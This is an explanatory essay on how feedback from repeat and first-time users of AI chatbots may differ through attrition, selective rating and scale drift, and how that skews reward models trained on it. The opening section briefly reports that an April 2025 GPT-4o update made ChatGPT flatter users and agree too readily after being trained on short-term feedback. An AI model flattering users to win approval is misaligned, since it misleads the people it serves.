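# Do repeat users give systematically different feedback than first-time users?

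## From a user's rating to a trained model

Companies that run AI systems such as chatbots and coding assistants collect user feedback and increasingly train later versions on it. Some of this feedback comes from first-time users, who are in their first session with a system, and the rest comes from repeat users, who have had earlier sessions with it. If the two groups judge the same answer differently, or if one group supplies far more of the ratings, training on the pooled feedback will produce a system that suits one group better than the other.

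In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made ChatGPT flatter users and agree with them too readily. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

### Kinds of feedback

Explicit feedback is a judgement a user gives on purpose. In a pairwise choice, the user picks the better of two answers to the same question. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) shows an earlier version of ChatGPT offering such pairs to a user, and describes Arena, a public site for comparing models, where people can also declare a tie. Some interfaces record how strongly the person prefers one answer, though developers often reduce this to a win or loss before training.

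Users can rate a single answer with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons or with stars, which allow more gradations. In user tests described in *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026), participants mostly preferred thumbs. They were unsure what a five-star rating was supposed to cover, and one complained of "too many shades of gray". But some saw thumbs as only a quick vote and looked for another way to report serious problems, such as a harmful answer. Thumbs data may therefore miss some of the most important complaints.

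A usage signal is behaviour that a developer reads as approval. Han, Chen and colleagues (*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, 2025) list continuing the conversation and returning the next day as possible signals, but they trained on emoji reactions at Meta. Nie, Guan and colleagues (*CharacterFlywheel*, 2026), writing about Meta's social chatbots, count a user as continuing if another message arrives within ten minutes. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues (*Improving Composer through real-time RL*) at Cursor, which makes a code editor, track whether the model's edits stay in the user's code and whether the user sends a dissatisfied follow-up.

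These readings can easily be wrong. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) finds positive feedback in only 1.25% of user messages and attributes this to people often ending the conversation once they are satisfied. A developer who treats continuing as approval would count those conversations as failures.

Explicit feedback is rare as well. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) followed 372 software developers who used a coding assistant for nine weeks. They produced about 36,000 turns of conversation and rated about 200 of them, or 0.6%. Those ratings fell in roughly 120 conversations, so at most about 120 of the developers, or a third, rated anything. Nie and colleagues found that users often delay feedback, skipping the thumbs-up when a chatbot asks a clarifying question and pressing it later, on the final answer or on a friendly goodbye.

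### How feedback becomes training

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Lambert breaks into three steps. Developers start with a language model that can follow instructions. They then collect human preferences and use them to train a reward model, which scores responses. Finally, they have the language model write responses to many prompts, score each response with the reward model, and adjust the language model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. The reward model replaces the human raters in this last step, so any skew in who they were or how they rated carries over into the scores.

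According to Lambert, professional workforces currently generate the preference data for the most popular models. User feedback is usually one reward among several. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a weighted set of signals covering correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April 2025 update added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to these signals. OpenAI also looks at thumbs, side-by-side choices and usage patterns when it tests a candidate model on a small number of users, so feedback influences which models it releases as well as how it trains them.

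Jackson and colleagues report that Cursor can ship an improved version of its Composer model as often as every five hours. Data collected in five hours very likely includes someone who codes with Composer all day, but probably not someone who opens it once a month.

For pairwise choices, the standard reward model uses a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

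Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers, and σ, the logistic function, converts any number into a probability. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is σ(1), or about 73%. Training adjusts the scores to make people's actual choices as probable as possible, by minimising the average of −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) over all the pairs. In this example the loss is 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if the person chose B, so the unexpected choice shifts the scores more. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding 10 to both changes nothing, and the method doesn't require an absolute measure of how good either answer is.

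Thumbs data call for a different approach, because there is no second answer to compare. Nie and colleagues train a classifier that predicts whether a response will get a thumbs-up:

P(thumbs-up) = σ(u)

where u is the model's score for that response, given the conversation so far. A score of −3 corresponds to a predicted chance of about 5%. The training label is 1 if the user pressed the button and 0 otherwise. That zero covers people who disliked the answer, people who liked it and moved on, and people who never press anything. The predicted rate therefore mixes the quality of the answer with the audience's willingness to press a button.

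Nie and colleagues found that the ratio of positive to negative labels varied so much between kinds of conversation, such as romantic role-play and image generation, that a classifier could do well by recognising the kind of conversation and ignoring the quality of the reply. If first-time and repeat users use a system for different tasks, the same shortcut could favour the tasks of whichever group presses the button more.

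### Three meanings of "repeat user"

"Repeat user" can mean someone who has used the system for a long time, someone who uses it often, or someone who has encountered one particular behaviour of the system many times.

Tenure is the time since a person first used the system, and activity level is how often they use it in a given period. Someone who signed up two years ago and asks one question a month has long tenure and low activity. A heavy user is a repeat user whose activity is far above the typical user's, whatever their tenure.

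Differences between heavy and light users can be mistaken for effects of experience. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, studied about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot over six months of 2024, grouping them by the number of days on which they used it. The more active users wrote more complex messages, did more professional work and completed more of their tasks. But people who became highly active already behaved differently early on, and individuals changed little. The complexity of their messages rose by 6–10% over time, while the differences between activity groups were about ten times as large as the changes within individuals. The study covers behaviour and not ratings, so it cannot show whether ratings follow the same pattern, but it gives good reason to distrust comparisons of heavy and light users as evidence of change.

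Exposure to a single behaviour is harder to see in a usage log. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models developed a habit of using goblins and gremlins in metaphors. Use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. OpenAI considered a single "little goblin" harmless and perhaps charming, but the habit became hard to miss as it spread. The company doesn't report ratings by number of exposures, so the episode illustrates how repeated exposure could matter but doesn't measure its effect. A heavy user could see such a habit dozens of times in their first week, while someone who has had an account for years but seldom opens the app might have seen it only once. A new release can also reset the count, because any habit it introduces is new to every user.

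### Four sources of a gap

Suppose first-time users give a chatbot 3.5 stars on average and repeat users give it 4.0. Dissatisfied users may have left, or stayed but stopped rating. Either would be a selection effect, in which the averages differ because different people are rating, even though nobody's opinion has changed. The gap could also come from within-user changes. Users may now think better of the chatbot, or they may express the same opinion with a higher number, which is called scale drift.

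One simple model accommodates all four:

rating = a + b × v + e

The developer sees this rating only if the person still uses the system and chooses to rate. The term v is the person's true evaluation of the answer, meaning what they actually think of it, even if they are mistaken. The offset a is how high the person's ratings run in general, and the scale b is how much their ratings differ for a given difference in opinion. The term e is noise, such as a passing mood or an accidental tap. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, cautions that preference data are judgements made under instructions and time pressure, and that a labeller may reward confidence even in a wrong answer.

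The sources can have the same effect on the average rating. Suppose 100 people have a = 3 and b = 1, and there is no noise. Half have v = 1 and give 4 stars, and the other half have v = 0 and give 3, so the average is 3.5. If half-stars are allowed, each change in the table raises the average to 4.0.

| Source of the gap | What changes | Ratings afterwards | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different people remain | The 50 people with v = 0 leave | 50 ratings of 4 | Seek out the views of people who left, if the system is meant for them |
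| Different people rate | The 50 people with v = 0 stay but stop rating | 50 ratings of 4 | Ask a random sample of users to rate |
| People use the scale differently | Everyone's a rises from 3 to 3.5 | 50 ratings of 4.5 and 50 of 3.5 | Adjust each person's numbers, or collect pairwise choices |
| The evaluation changes | Everyone's v rises by 0.5 | 50 ratings of 4.5 and 50 of 3.5 | Often none |

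Departure and silence produce identical ratings, but a record of who still logs in would tell them apart. Scale drift and a changed evaluation are harder to distinguish, because adding half a star to a has exactly the same effect as adding half a point to v. Collecting more ratings of the same kind will not help. The developer needs other evidence, such as how often people pick this chatbot's answers over a rival's, and even that would miss an equal rise in people's opinion of all chatbots. A change in b is easier to detect. If b doubles to 2, the average also reaches 4.0, but the ratings spread out to 5 and 3.

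Sources can also cancel each other out. If the 50 people with v = 0 leave and the remaining people's evaluation falls from 1 to 0.5, the average stays at 3.5. A developer who finds no gap between first-time and repeat users therefore can't conclude that nothing happened.

### Why the source matters

Each source calls for a different response, and the wrong one can make matters worse. When users leave, the right response depends largely on whom the system is for. A company that builds a tool for professional programmers may be content to learn from the programmers who stayed, in which case it has nothing to correct. A company that wants to serve the general public does need to correct for the users who left, and giving extra weight to the less satisfied repeat users only works if some of them remain. In the example above none do, so the developer would have to contact the people who left or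 go back to the ratings from their first sessions. If dissatisfied users have stopped rating but still use the system, the developer can ask them for feedback.

An obvious fix for scale drift is to subtract each person's average rating from all of their ratings. This removes the offset, but it also removes any real change in the person's evaluation, so someone who has come to value the system highly looks the same as someone who never did. Pairwise choices avoid problems of offset and scale because users don't give a number. However, they don't correct for selection, since a reward model fitted to the choices of users who stayed and answered will reflect those users' tastes.

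No single remedy suits every change in how users evaluate answers, and some changes are worth preserving. A repeat user who has learned to recognise invented references may mark down an answer that would once have seemed impressive. The later rating is better information, and a developer might reasonably give it more weight. A user who is tired of goblins is also reporting accurately, but in that case the chatbot's habit needs fixing, not the data. The act of rating may also change people's taste. Lambert lists as an open question how repetitive labelling shifts labellers' preferences. Usage signals add a complication, because a person can want to return to an experience while liking it less.

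## Who keeps using a system and who rates it

Selection effects can make feedback from repeat users differ from that of first-time users, because some people leave after a session or two and only some of those who stay give ratings.

### How leaving moves the average

Suppose 100 people try a chatbot and score it out of 100 in their first session. Fifty give it 80 and fifty give it 40, so the mean is 60. Over the next month, 5 of the satisfied people and 30 of the dissatisfied people leave. The remaining 65 all rate the chatbot again and give the same score as before. Their mean is (45 × 80 + 20 × 40) / 65, or 67.7. The mean is 7.7 points higher among repeat users only because more of the dissatisfied people left, but a developer who compared the two averages could easily conclude that people come to like the chatbot more as they use it.

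A general formula gives the size of the gap:

mean among those who stay − mean among everyone = Cov(S, rating) / P(S = 1)

Here S is 1 for a person who stays and 0 for a person who leaves. The covariance, Cov, is positive when people who give higher ratings are more likely to stay. In the example, the covariance is 5 and 65% of people stay, so the gap is 5 / 0.65, or 7.7. People leaving doesn't create a gap by itself. If half of each group had left, the covariance would be zero and the mean would still be 60. The formula also works for the choice to rate, with S equal to 1 for people who give a rating.

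People tend to abandon products they dislike, which usually raises the average rating among repeat users. But departures can also lower it. Someone who uses a chatbot to write job applications and gets a job may have no reason to come back, while an employee whose company requires the tool will keep using it even if they dislike it. If 30 of the satisfied people and 5 of the dissatisfied people had left, the mean would have fallen to 52.3.

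The developer can detect this kind of gap by looking up the first-session scores of the people who stayed. In the original example, those scores also average 67.7, so the whole difference existed before anyone became a repeat user.

### Heavy users differ from the start

Ordinary usage logs make it hard to tell whether real users sort themselves in this way, because people who use a chatbot on only a few days vastly outnumber heavy users. Hicke and Tomlinson designed their study of Microsoft's Bing Copilot to address this problem. They excluded everyone who had used the service between January and March 2024, so that most users from April onwards would be new. They then drew about 250 people for each number of active days, from one day to 50 or more. This gave them 11,905 people and 812,650 conversations, ending in September 2024. For comparison, they also drew about 1,000 conversations a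 day from new users as a whole.

To look for changes within individuals, the researchers split each person's active days into quarters and compared the first quarter with the last. Message complexity rose slightly, and the share of conversations in which the user completed their task rose by 0–2%. Over the same months, the corresponding changes in the user population were about three times as large. The differences between users with different activity levels were much larger still, and were visible from people's early conversations.

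A change in who is using a system can easily look like learning. Simple factual lookups fell from 62.4% of conversations in the first ten days of the study to 49.2% in the last ten, while requests to write or edit text rose from 6.1% to 11.6%. Most of this trend came from new users with different habits, rather than from people discovering more ambitious uses. When Hicke and Tomlinson grouped people who were active on four days or fewer by when they started, they found the same shift from earlier to later starters.

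Today's repeat users had their first sessions months ago, when a different kind of person was signing up. The gap between them and today's first-time users therefore reflects both who signed up in each period and who stayed. Hicke and Tomlinson count Anthropic's comparison of Claude users by tenure among the analyses that don't necessarily show how individuals change.

Heavy users also use the system for different tasks. Programming made up 5.1% of conversations among people active on ten days or fewer and 8.9% among the most active group, while travel made up 3.2% and 1.2%. The most active group completed summarising tasks more often, by 19.3 percentage points, but did slightly worse at navigating to websites. If people give better ratings when they complete their tasks, heavy users would probably have given higher ratings than other people from their first day. The study contains no ratings,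 so we can't confirm this from its data.

In every activity group, the number of different kinds of task a person used Copilot for fell by roughly 10–30% between the first and last quarters. People seem to have settled on a few uses. If they kept the uses that worked well, their average rating would rise because they had stopped asking for things the system did badly, even if their opinion of any particular answer stayed the same.

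The measure of task completion is weak. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, assigned the labels. When the two researchers checked 300 WildChat conversations by hand, they agreed with each other on only 62%, with a kappa of 0.25, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The model agreed with one of them 52% of the time and with the other 39%. These figures overstate the problem somewhat because the sample had unusually many hard cases. The researchers estimate agreement of 72% and 81% across ordinary conversations. Many disagreements were about conversations with no real task, such as one where the user typed only "Hi". Hicke and Tomlinson therefore treat completion as a sign of how concrete the request was. Heavy users may be asking clearer questions without necessarily getting better answers.

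The study also can't show why people stopped using Copilot. Its least active group combines people who gave up on it, people who needed it only occasionally and people who first tried it in September. Averages could hide individuals who changed in opposite directions. The data come from one product in 2024, and people may adapt more to the far more capable systems of 2026.

### The skew in public data

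Researchers outside AI companies often have to rely on public conversation logs. One of the most widely used is WildChat, whose creators offered free access to GPT models in exchange for permission to share the conversations. It has been used to train models and build benchmarks. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) describes WildChat as closer to real user needs than another collection, LMSYS-Chat-1M. That may well be true, but it shows little about how well WildChat reflects those needs, because the LMSYS-Chat-1M conversations come from people who had gone to a website to compare models.

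Hicke and Tomlinson compared WildChat with Copilot using Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how different two distributions are (0 means identical). When they compared what people used conversations for, WildChat's divergence was 0.34 from Copilot's least active users and 0.26 from its most active users. For subject matter, the figures were 0.28 and 0.19. WildChat therefore most resembles Copilot's heavy users, though not very closely. Even WildChat's least active users devoted 14.5% of their conversations to programming and 21.6% to creative writing, compared with 5.1% and 3.5% for Copilot's least active users.

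The likely reason is that WildChat ran on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and where few casual users would come across it. Some of the "users" are programs. Repeated templates account for 39% of the full dataset, and Hicke and Tomlinson dropped everything from September 2024 onwards to avoid the worst of this. They could identify people only by scrambled IP addresses, so their findings about individual WildChat users are less reliable than those about the dataset as a whole.

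*Show or Tell?* (Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno, 2026) analysed 211,414 WildChat requests from 18,964 users. The 2,092 long-term users, defined as those who had started at least ten conversations over more than two weeks, were 11% of the users and wrote 28% of the requests. Their requests changed somewhat between their first and twentieth conversations. They gave bare instructions less often and more often combined a request with background material, and their phrasing became more settled.

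A reward model trained on feedback inferred from these conversations would be biased towards the tastes of heavy users. The logs alone can't establish how those tastes differ from the public's, so we can't tell from them whether the model's scores would be too high or too low for the public.

### Who gives feedback

In many systems, most users who stay never rate anything, so far more people are missing from the feedback data because they don't rate than because they left. For *Constraining Participation* (2024), Cooper and Zafiroglu surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023 about the feedback they gave. Daily users were more likely than others to have used the thumbs buttons, and people who had worked with AI tools before ChatGPT were more likely to have written comments.

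Both associations were weak. Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one, was 0.17 for daily use and 0.15 for earlier experience with AI tools. Daily users also have more chances to rate answers, so they would be more likely to have done so at least once even if they were no more likely than anyone else to rate a given answer. This makes little difference for a reward model, because daily users would supply more of the ratings it learns from in either case.

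Cooper and Zafiroglu's survey can't be used to estimate what share of all users give feedback, because they sought out people who had given it, partly through forums for AI enthusiasts. Of their respondents, 84% had used at least one feedback feature. Just over half of those who used the thumbs buttons said they did so at least about half the times they used ChatGPT. This is hard to reconcile with *Reading Between the Lines*, in which software developers rated 0.6% of turns, although a person could rate once per visit and still leave most turns unrated. Among the 78 respondents who hadn't used any of the features, the most common reason, given by about a third, was that they didn't know they could. New users are probably the least likely to know, so first-time users would make up a smaller share of the ratings than of the user base.

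None of this shows whether people who rate are more favourable than those who don't. Researchers have studied that question for much longer in product reviews.

### Early and late reviewers

Hu, Pavlou and Zhang (2017), in *On Self-Selection Biases in Online Product Reviews*, distinguish two biases. Acquisition bias arises because people mostly buy things they expect to like, and underreporting bias arises because not every buyer writes a review. Chatbot feedback has close equivalents of both, because people choose whether to keep using a system and whether to rate it.

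Acquisition bias can change over a product's life. Li and Hitt (2007), in *Self Selection and Information Role of Online Product Reviews*, model a buyer's benefit from a book as

x + τq − p

where x is how much the book appeals before purchase, for instance because of its author, q is how good the person finds it on reading, τ is how much that matters relative to the initial appeal, and p is the price. Before there are any reviews, people have low expectations of q, so only those with a high x buy. If x and q go together, as they would for fans of the author, the first reviewers will like the book more than the average reader would. Later buyers read those reviews, take them at face value and are more likely to be disappointed. Ratings fall although no reader has changed their opinion.

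Li and Hitt tested this on 2,203 hardback books on Amazon. The average rating declined for 71% of the books, rose for 18% and showed no clear trend for the rest. Across all the books, the average t weeks after release was approximately

3.89 + 0.42 × e^(−0.156t)

so a typical book started at 4.31 stars and was down to 3.98 after ten weeks. Leaving out each book's first five reviews, which might have come from the author's friends, barely changed the result. Declines were more common for authors with more previous books, who presumably had more fans. For 427 books, the average dropped below its long-run level before recovering, which fits the idea that glowing early reviews drew in people whom the book didn't suit. The shares of books with a significant trend are probably too high, however, because each average includes all the earlier reviews and successive averages are therefore not independent.

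Godes and Silva (2012), in *Sequential and Temporal Dynamics of Online Opinion*, separated the effect of time since a book's release from the effect of the order of its reviews. Once they controlled for the calendar date, ratings rose with time since release, so the decline in earlier studies may partly reflect changes that affected all books at once. But each successive review was lower on average than the one before, even after they controlled for time, the book and the reviewer. One explanation they support is that when earlier reviewers differ greatly from one another, readers find it harder to judge which reviews apply to them and more often buy the wrong book.

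The two studies disagree about the effect of time, but both find that later reviewers are less satisfied and attribute this partly to mistaken purchases. The comparison with chatbots is inexact because a reader normally reviews a book once, while a chatbot user can rate hundreds of answers. Still, the studies suggest that long-term chatbot users may include many early enthusiasts who would have given high ratings from the start, which would raise repeat users' average rating relative to newcomers'. The calendar date matters for chatbots too, because a developer who compares ratings from January with ratings from June will mix differences between users with differences between versions of the model.

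Selection among people who post can have the opposite effect. Themes (2013) describes simulations co-authored by the marketing researcher Wendy Moe. As opinions became more varied, they attracted highly involved people who were more negative and deterred less involved people who were more positive, and average ratings gradually declined. If the most committed raters of a chatbot are also the most critical, ratings from repeat users could be lower than the opinions of repeat users as a whole.

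### Why moderate opinions go missing

People with strong opinions are overrepresented in reviews. *The polarity of online reviews* (Schoenmueller, Netzer and Stahl, 2020) examined more than 280 million reviews on 25 platforms and found that most were at the positive end of the scale, some were at the negative end and few were in the middle. The usual explanation is that people get more out of sharing a strong opinion. *What Drives Extremity Bias in Online Reviews?* (Brandes, Godes and Mayzlin, 2019) proposes another explanation, that people with moderate experiences forget sooner about writing a review.

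In their model, a customer who hasn't yet written a review does so with probability r in each period, and otherwise drops out of the pool of potential reviewers with probability φ. The share who ever write a review is

r / (1 − (1 − φ)(1 − r))

Suppose everyone in the pool has a 10% chance of writing a review in each period (r), and those who don't write one have a 10% chance of leaving the pool (φ) after an extreme experience and a 30% chance after a moderate one. Then 53% of people with extreme experiences eventually write a review, compared with 27% of people with moderate ones, even though both groups are equally willing to write one in any period while they remain in the pool.

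Brandes and colleagues tested the idea with a European travel site, which randomly assigned customers to get a review reminder one, two, five or nine days after their trip. Customers who had received a reminder wrote 10% fewer extreme reviews than customers who were the same number of days past their trip but hadn't yet received one. Their model predicts that reminders would have increased the share of extreme reviews if strong feelings alone drove people to write.

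When people with moderate opinions don't leave reviews, the effect on the average rating depends on which extreme is more common. Positive reviews dominate on most review platforms, so the average goes up. It would go down for a product that most people find mediocre and a few find infuriating.

Brandes and colleagues also cite evidence from Schoenmueller and colleagues that frequent reviewers post more moderate reviews, presumably because they are less selective about what they review. If this holds for chatbots, frequent raters will give ratings closer to the middle, while people who rate once will mostly be delighted or angry. A developer could mistake this for a change in the scale b, the number of points a person's rating moves for a given difference in opinion.

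The timing of a request for feedback affects who answers. *The weekend effect in online reviews* (2025) reports that weekend reviews are more negative, mainly because people who tend to write negative reviews are more likely to post then. Review requests sent at the weekend also brought in more negative reviews. Ratings of a chatbot that people use for work on weekdays and for leisure at weekends could show a similar pattern, and a developer who asked for ratings only on weekdays or only at weekends would not notice it.

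### Ratings missing not at random

Statisticians classify missing data by what determines whether a value is missing. Let X be everyone's ratings of everything, including the ratings they never gave, and let R record which of them the developer has. The ratings are missing completely at random if

P(R | X) = P(R)

so that opinions have no bearing on who rates what. They are missing at random, a weaker condition, if

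P(R | X) = P(R | X_observed)

so that whatever determines the gaps is in the data the developer already has. If the chance of a rating still depends on the unseen rating itself, the data are missing not at random. A model fitted to the available ratings as if nothing were missing will then usually be biased, and collecting more ratings in the same way will not remove the bias.

Marlin, Zemel and colleagues (2012), in *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption*, tested this on LaunchCast, an internet radio service run by Yahoo on which listeners could rate the song that was playing. In 2006 they asked listeners how often they rated songs, depending on what they thought of them. These are the answers from 5,400 people who had already rated at least ten of the songs in the study:

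| Opinion of the song | Share who say they rate such songs "very often" |
|---|---|
| Love | 94% |
| Like | 73% |
| Neutral | 37% |
| Don't like | 64% |
| Hate | 78% |

About 65% of respondents said their opinion of a song affected whether they rated it. Marlin and colleagues then gave each person ten randomly chosen songs to rate and compared these ratings with the ones the same people had volunteered while listening. Four- and five-star ratings were many times rarer for the random songs.

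The study also tested whether people simply used the stars differently in the survey. Among all 35,786 participants, there were about 1,700 cases in which someone had rated the same song in both settings, and the two ratings mostly agreed. People used roughly the same scale in both, so the difference came mainly from which songs they rated. Listeners chose which songs to rate and could also steer the station towards music they liked, and both raised the average rating.

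Chatbot users also choose what to ask, and the narrowing range of tasks among Copilot users suggests that they become more selective with experience. A repeat user who asks only for things the chatbot does well is like a LaunchCast listener whose station has learned their taste. However, LaunchCast listeners had a reason to mark down bad songs, because their ratings changed what the station played next. A thumbs-down on a chatbot's answer often has no visible effect, so chatbot users may be less inclined to report answers they dislike. The LaunchCast participants had also volunteered for the study by clicking a link, and the table covers only people who already rated songs, so it provides little evidence about listeners who never did.

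How much a developer can do with its existing logs depends on why ratings are missing. Suppose daily users press the thumbs buttons more often than monthly users, but within each group the decision has nothing to do with what people think of the answer. The developer knows how often each person uses the system, so it can give more weight to ratings from people who seldom rate, a method called inverse-propensity weighting. If people press the button because they are pleased or annoyed, the developer can't recover the missing opinions from usage records. It would need ratings from people who wouldn't otherwise have given them, as Marlin and colleagues obtained with their random songs.

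### When leaving and silence combine

Differences in which users choose to rate can add to the effect of users leaving or hide it. In the example with 100 people, 45 satisfied and 20 dissatisfied users remained after a month. If all of them rate, the mean is 67.7. If only 20% of the satisfied users and 10% of the dissatisfied users rate, the developer receives nine scores of 80 and two of 40, and the mean rises to 72.7.

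If 45% of the dissatisfied users give a rating while only 20% of the satisfied users still do, the developer receives nine scores of 80 and nine of 40. The mean is 60, the same as in the first session, although 35 people have left and 47 of the remaining 65 have given no rating.

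## How people's use of a rating scale shifts

Scale drift can change people's ratings of a chatbot without any change in their opinion, even if everyone who tries it keeps rating it. Someone who once gave three stars to an acceptable answer may later give three stars to a disappointing one. In the model rating = a + b × v + e, the offset a or the scale b changes while the true evaluation v stays the same.

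People's use of a rating scale can drift individually, as when someone becomes more generous with practice, or because a norm shifts for everyone at once. Individual drift can make repeat users rate differently from first-time users on the same day, while a shifting norm makes this year's ratings differ from last year's, whoever gives them. Following one person over time can't separate the two, because the person gains experience over the same period in which the norm may shift.

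### Drift in Netflix ratings

In *Collaborative Filtering with Temporal Dynamics*, Koren (2009) analysed more than 100 million star ratings that about half a million Netflix customers gave to 17,770 films between the end of 1999 and the end of 2005. In early 2004 the average rating jumped from about 3.4 stars to above 3.6.

Most customers in the data gave their first rating in 2004 or later, but ratings also jumped among people who had been rating since before 2003, so Koren rejected the explanation that newcomers were easier to please. The remaining explanations were that Netflix might have become better at matching people with films, or that people might have become more generous with stars, perhaps because Netflix had changed the label on five stars from something like "superb movie" to "loved it".

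To tell whether ratings rose because recommendations improved or because people used the scale differently, Koren split each predicted rating into a part that depends on how well the film suits the customer and a part that doesn't. The first part rose steadily from early 2004, which fits improving recommendations. The second part jumped once, by a smaller amount, at the start of 2004, which suggests that people also began to use the scale differently. Koren couldn't establish why, and the change of labels is only a hypothesis.

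The model behind this analysis starts with a simple prediction that ignores time:

predicted rating = μ + a_u + f_i

Here μ is the average of all ratings, a_u is the customer's offset, and f_i is how far the film's ratings are above or below average. In Koren's example, μ is 3.7, *Titanic* gets 0.5 stars more than the average film, and a customer called Joe gives 0.3 stars less than the average customer. Joe's predicted rating of *Titanic* is 3.7 − 0.3 + 0.5, or 3.9.

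Koren then lets the offset depend on the day t:

a_u(t) = a_u + α_u × dev_u(t) + d_u,t

dev_u(t) = sign(t − t_u) × |t − t_u|^0.4

The date t_u is the average date of the customer's ratings, so dev_u is negative before that date and positive after it. The coefficient α_u is the customer's personal rate of drift, and d_u,t is an adjustment for a single day. The model learns both from the ratings. Koren chose the exponent 0.4 because it gave the best predictions. Since the exponent is below 1, the drift slows with distance from the average date.

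Suppose Joe's α is 0.02. One hundred days after his average date, dev is 100^0.4, or 6.3, so his offset has risen by 0.13 and the prediction for *Titanic* is 4.03. One hundred days before that date, it would have been 3.77, so the prediction rises by about a quarter of a star in 200 days. If he is also in a good mood on the later date and d is 0.2, the prediction becomes 4.23.

Koren trained the model on earlier ratings and tested it on later ones. The errors below are root mean squared errors, which measure the typical gap in stars between predicted and actual ratings, with extra weight on large misses. Each row adds one element to the model in the row above.

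| What can change over time | Prediction error |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.9799 |
| How well people rate each film | 0.9771 |
| Each customer's offset, gradually | 0.9731 |
| Each customer's offset, on single days | 0.9605 |
| Each customer's scale, including on single days | 0.9555 |

Errors on this dataset fall within a narrow range, so even these small improvements are meaningful. Netflix's own recommender had an error of 0.9514, and the last model in the table comes close to that without using any information about which films suit which customers. A later version of *Collaborative Filtering with Temporal Dynamics* notes that the winning team took almost three years to reach the 10% improvement required for Netflix's prize.

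Adjusting for single days reduced the error by about three times as much as adjusting for gradual drift did. Koren found that the ratings a customer gives on one day tend to cluster around a single value. The customer's mood could cause this, or each rating could influence the next, or another member of the household could be using the account. None of these has much to do with experience. Much of the change in people's offsets therefore seems short-lived, and a developer who compared a few of someone's early ratings with a few later ones could easily mistake a one-day shift for a trend.

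Two features of the model limit what it can show about scale drift. A customer's offset captures any change that affects all of their ratings, so it also rises if they come to enjoy films more. The model also has no term for a shift that affects everyone on the same date, so its film and customer terms have to absorb the 2004 jump, and some of what looks like personal drift is probably a change in the norm.

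Old ratings can still be useful when people's use of the scale drifts. Koren tried giving older film ratings less weight and found that predictions were best when those ratings kept their full weight, because they still held useful information about people's tastes and about which films resemble each other. The case for keeping old chatbot ratings is weaker because, unlike a film, a chatbot changes with every release.

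Later research on recommender systems has focused more on changes in people's tastes than on changes in how they use the rating scale. *Temporal Matrix Factorization for Tracking Concept Drift in Individual User Preferences* (Lo, Liao and Chang, 2015) estimates how each person's tastes change from one period to the next. Its method reduced prediction error by about 5% on ratings from Ciao, one of four real datasets used, and most of the gain came from people whose tastes were changing.

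*MEMOIR* (Bae, 2026) gives each of 99,355 Amazon shoppers a drift score that combines changes in the categories they buy from, the variance of their ratings and how often they try new items. A shopper who switches from headphones to coats would get a higher score even if they used the rating scale exactly as before. Koren's offset measures scale drift more closely, although it also mixes in real changes of opinion.

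### Noise when people rate the same thing twice

One way to look for scale drift is to ask people to rate the same thing again. *Human Uncertainty and Ranking Error* (2017) describes an experiment in which people rated film trailers several times. Only 35% rated consistently, while about half used two different values and 15% used three or more.

This inconsistency could be random noise rather than drift. Noise averages out over many ratings because it moves them up as often as down, while drift remains in the average because it moves them in one direction. But noise makes drift hard to see in one person's record. Suppose a person's ratings have a random error with a standard deviation of 0.6 stars, and their offset rises by 0.2 stars. The difference between their ratings of the same film before and after the rise then has a standard deviation of 0.6 × √2, or 0.85 stars, more than four times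 the drift. If the person re-rated 100 films, the standard error of the average difference would fall to 0.085 stars and the drift would probably be detectable, provided they spread the ratings over many days so that one mood didn't affect them all.

Few people would re-rate 100 films. A developer could instead ask 100 people to re-rate one film each. This would reveal an average shift of 0.2 just as well, but it wouldn't show whose ratings had drifted. So developers can detect a shift across a group much more easily than they can correct for one user's drift.

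Noise can also mislead a developer choosing between systems. According to *Human Uncertainty and Ranking Error*, one recommender can score better than another on people's first ratings but worse when the same people rate again.

### Rising scores in online marketplaces

The clearest evidence of a shifting norm comes from marketplaces where buyers rate sellers. In *Reputation Inflation*, Filippas, Horton and Golden (2020) studied a large online labour market where employers hire freelancers for tasks such as programming and data entry. The average rating rose from 3.74 stars at the start of 2007 to 4.85 in May 2016, and the share of contracts with a perfect rating from 33% to 85%. Ratings also rose in the four other marketplaces they had data on: a competing labour market, a home-sharing site, a rental market for a durable asset and a market for local services.

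Ratings might have risen because employers were getting better work. To check, Filippas and colleagues looked for other measures of satisfaction that were under less pressure to rise. One was a private rating, which the platform collected alongside the public one and initially promised not to show to freelancers or other employers. Over nine months in 2014 and 2015, average private ratings fell while public ratings of the same contracts rose slightly. Of the employers who said privately that they would definitely not hire the freelancer again, 28.4% publicly gave four or more stars.

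The other measure was the text of employers' reviews. The researchers trained a model on early reviews to predict the star rating from the words, then applied it to later ones. Between 2006 and 2016 the average rating rose from 3.96 to 4.86, but the average prediction reached only 4.25. Changes in the text therefore did not account for 0.61 stars, or 68%, of the 0.90-star rise. When they trained the model on a larger set of reviews from later years, the unexplained share was 57%. *Reputation in the Long-Run* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2017), an earlier version of the study, attributed at least 35–45% of the rise to lower standards.

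These percentages could be too low or too high. Filippas and colleagues point out that the method underestimates inflation if employers also started writing more flattering reviews. But a model that predicts ratings imperfectly tends to pull its predictions towards the average, so a real improvement in the work would look smaller in the predictions than it was, and the remainder would count as inflation. The researchers also compared ratings without a prediction model. Employers who called the work "terrible" gave it 1.4 stars on average in 2008 and 2.4 stars in 2015, which is hard to explain without a change in how employers used the scale.

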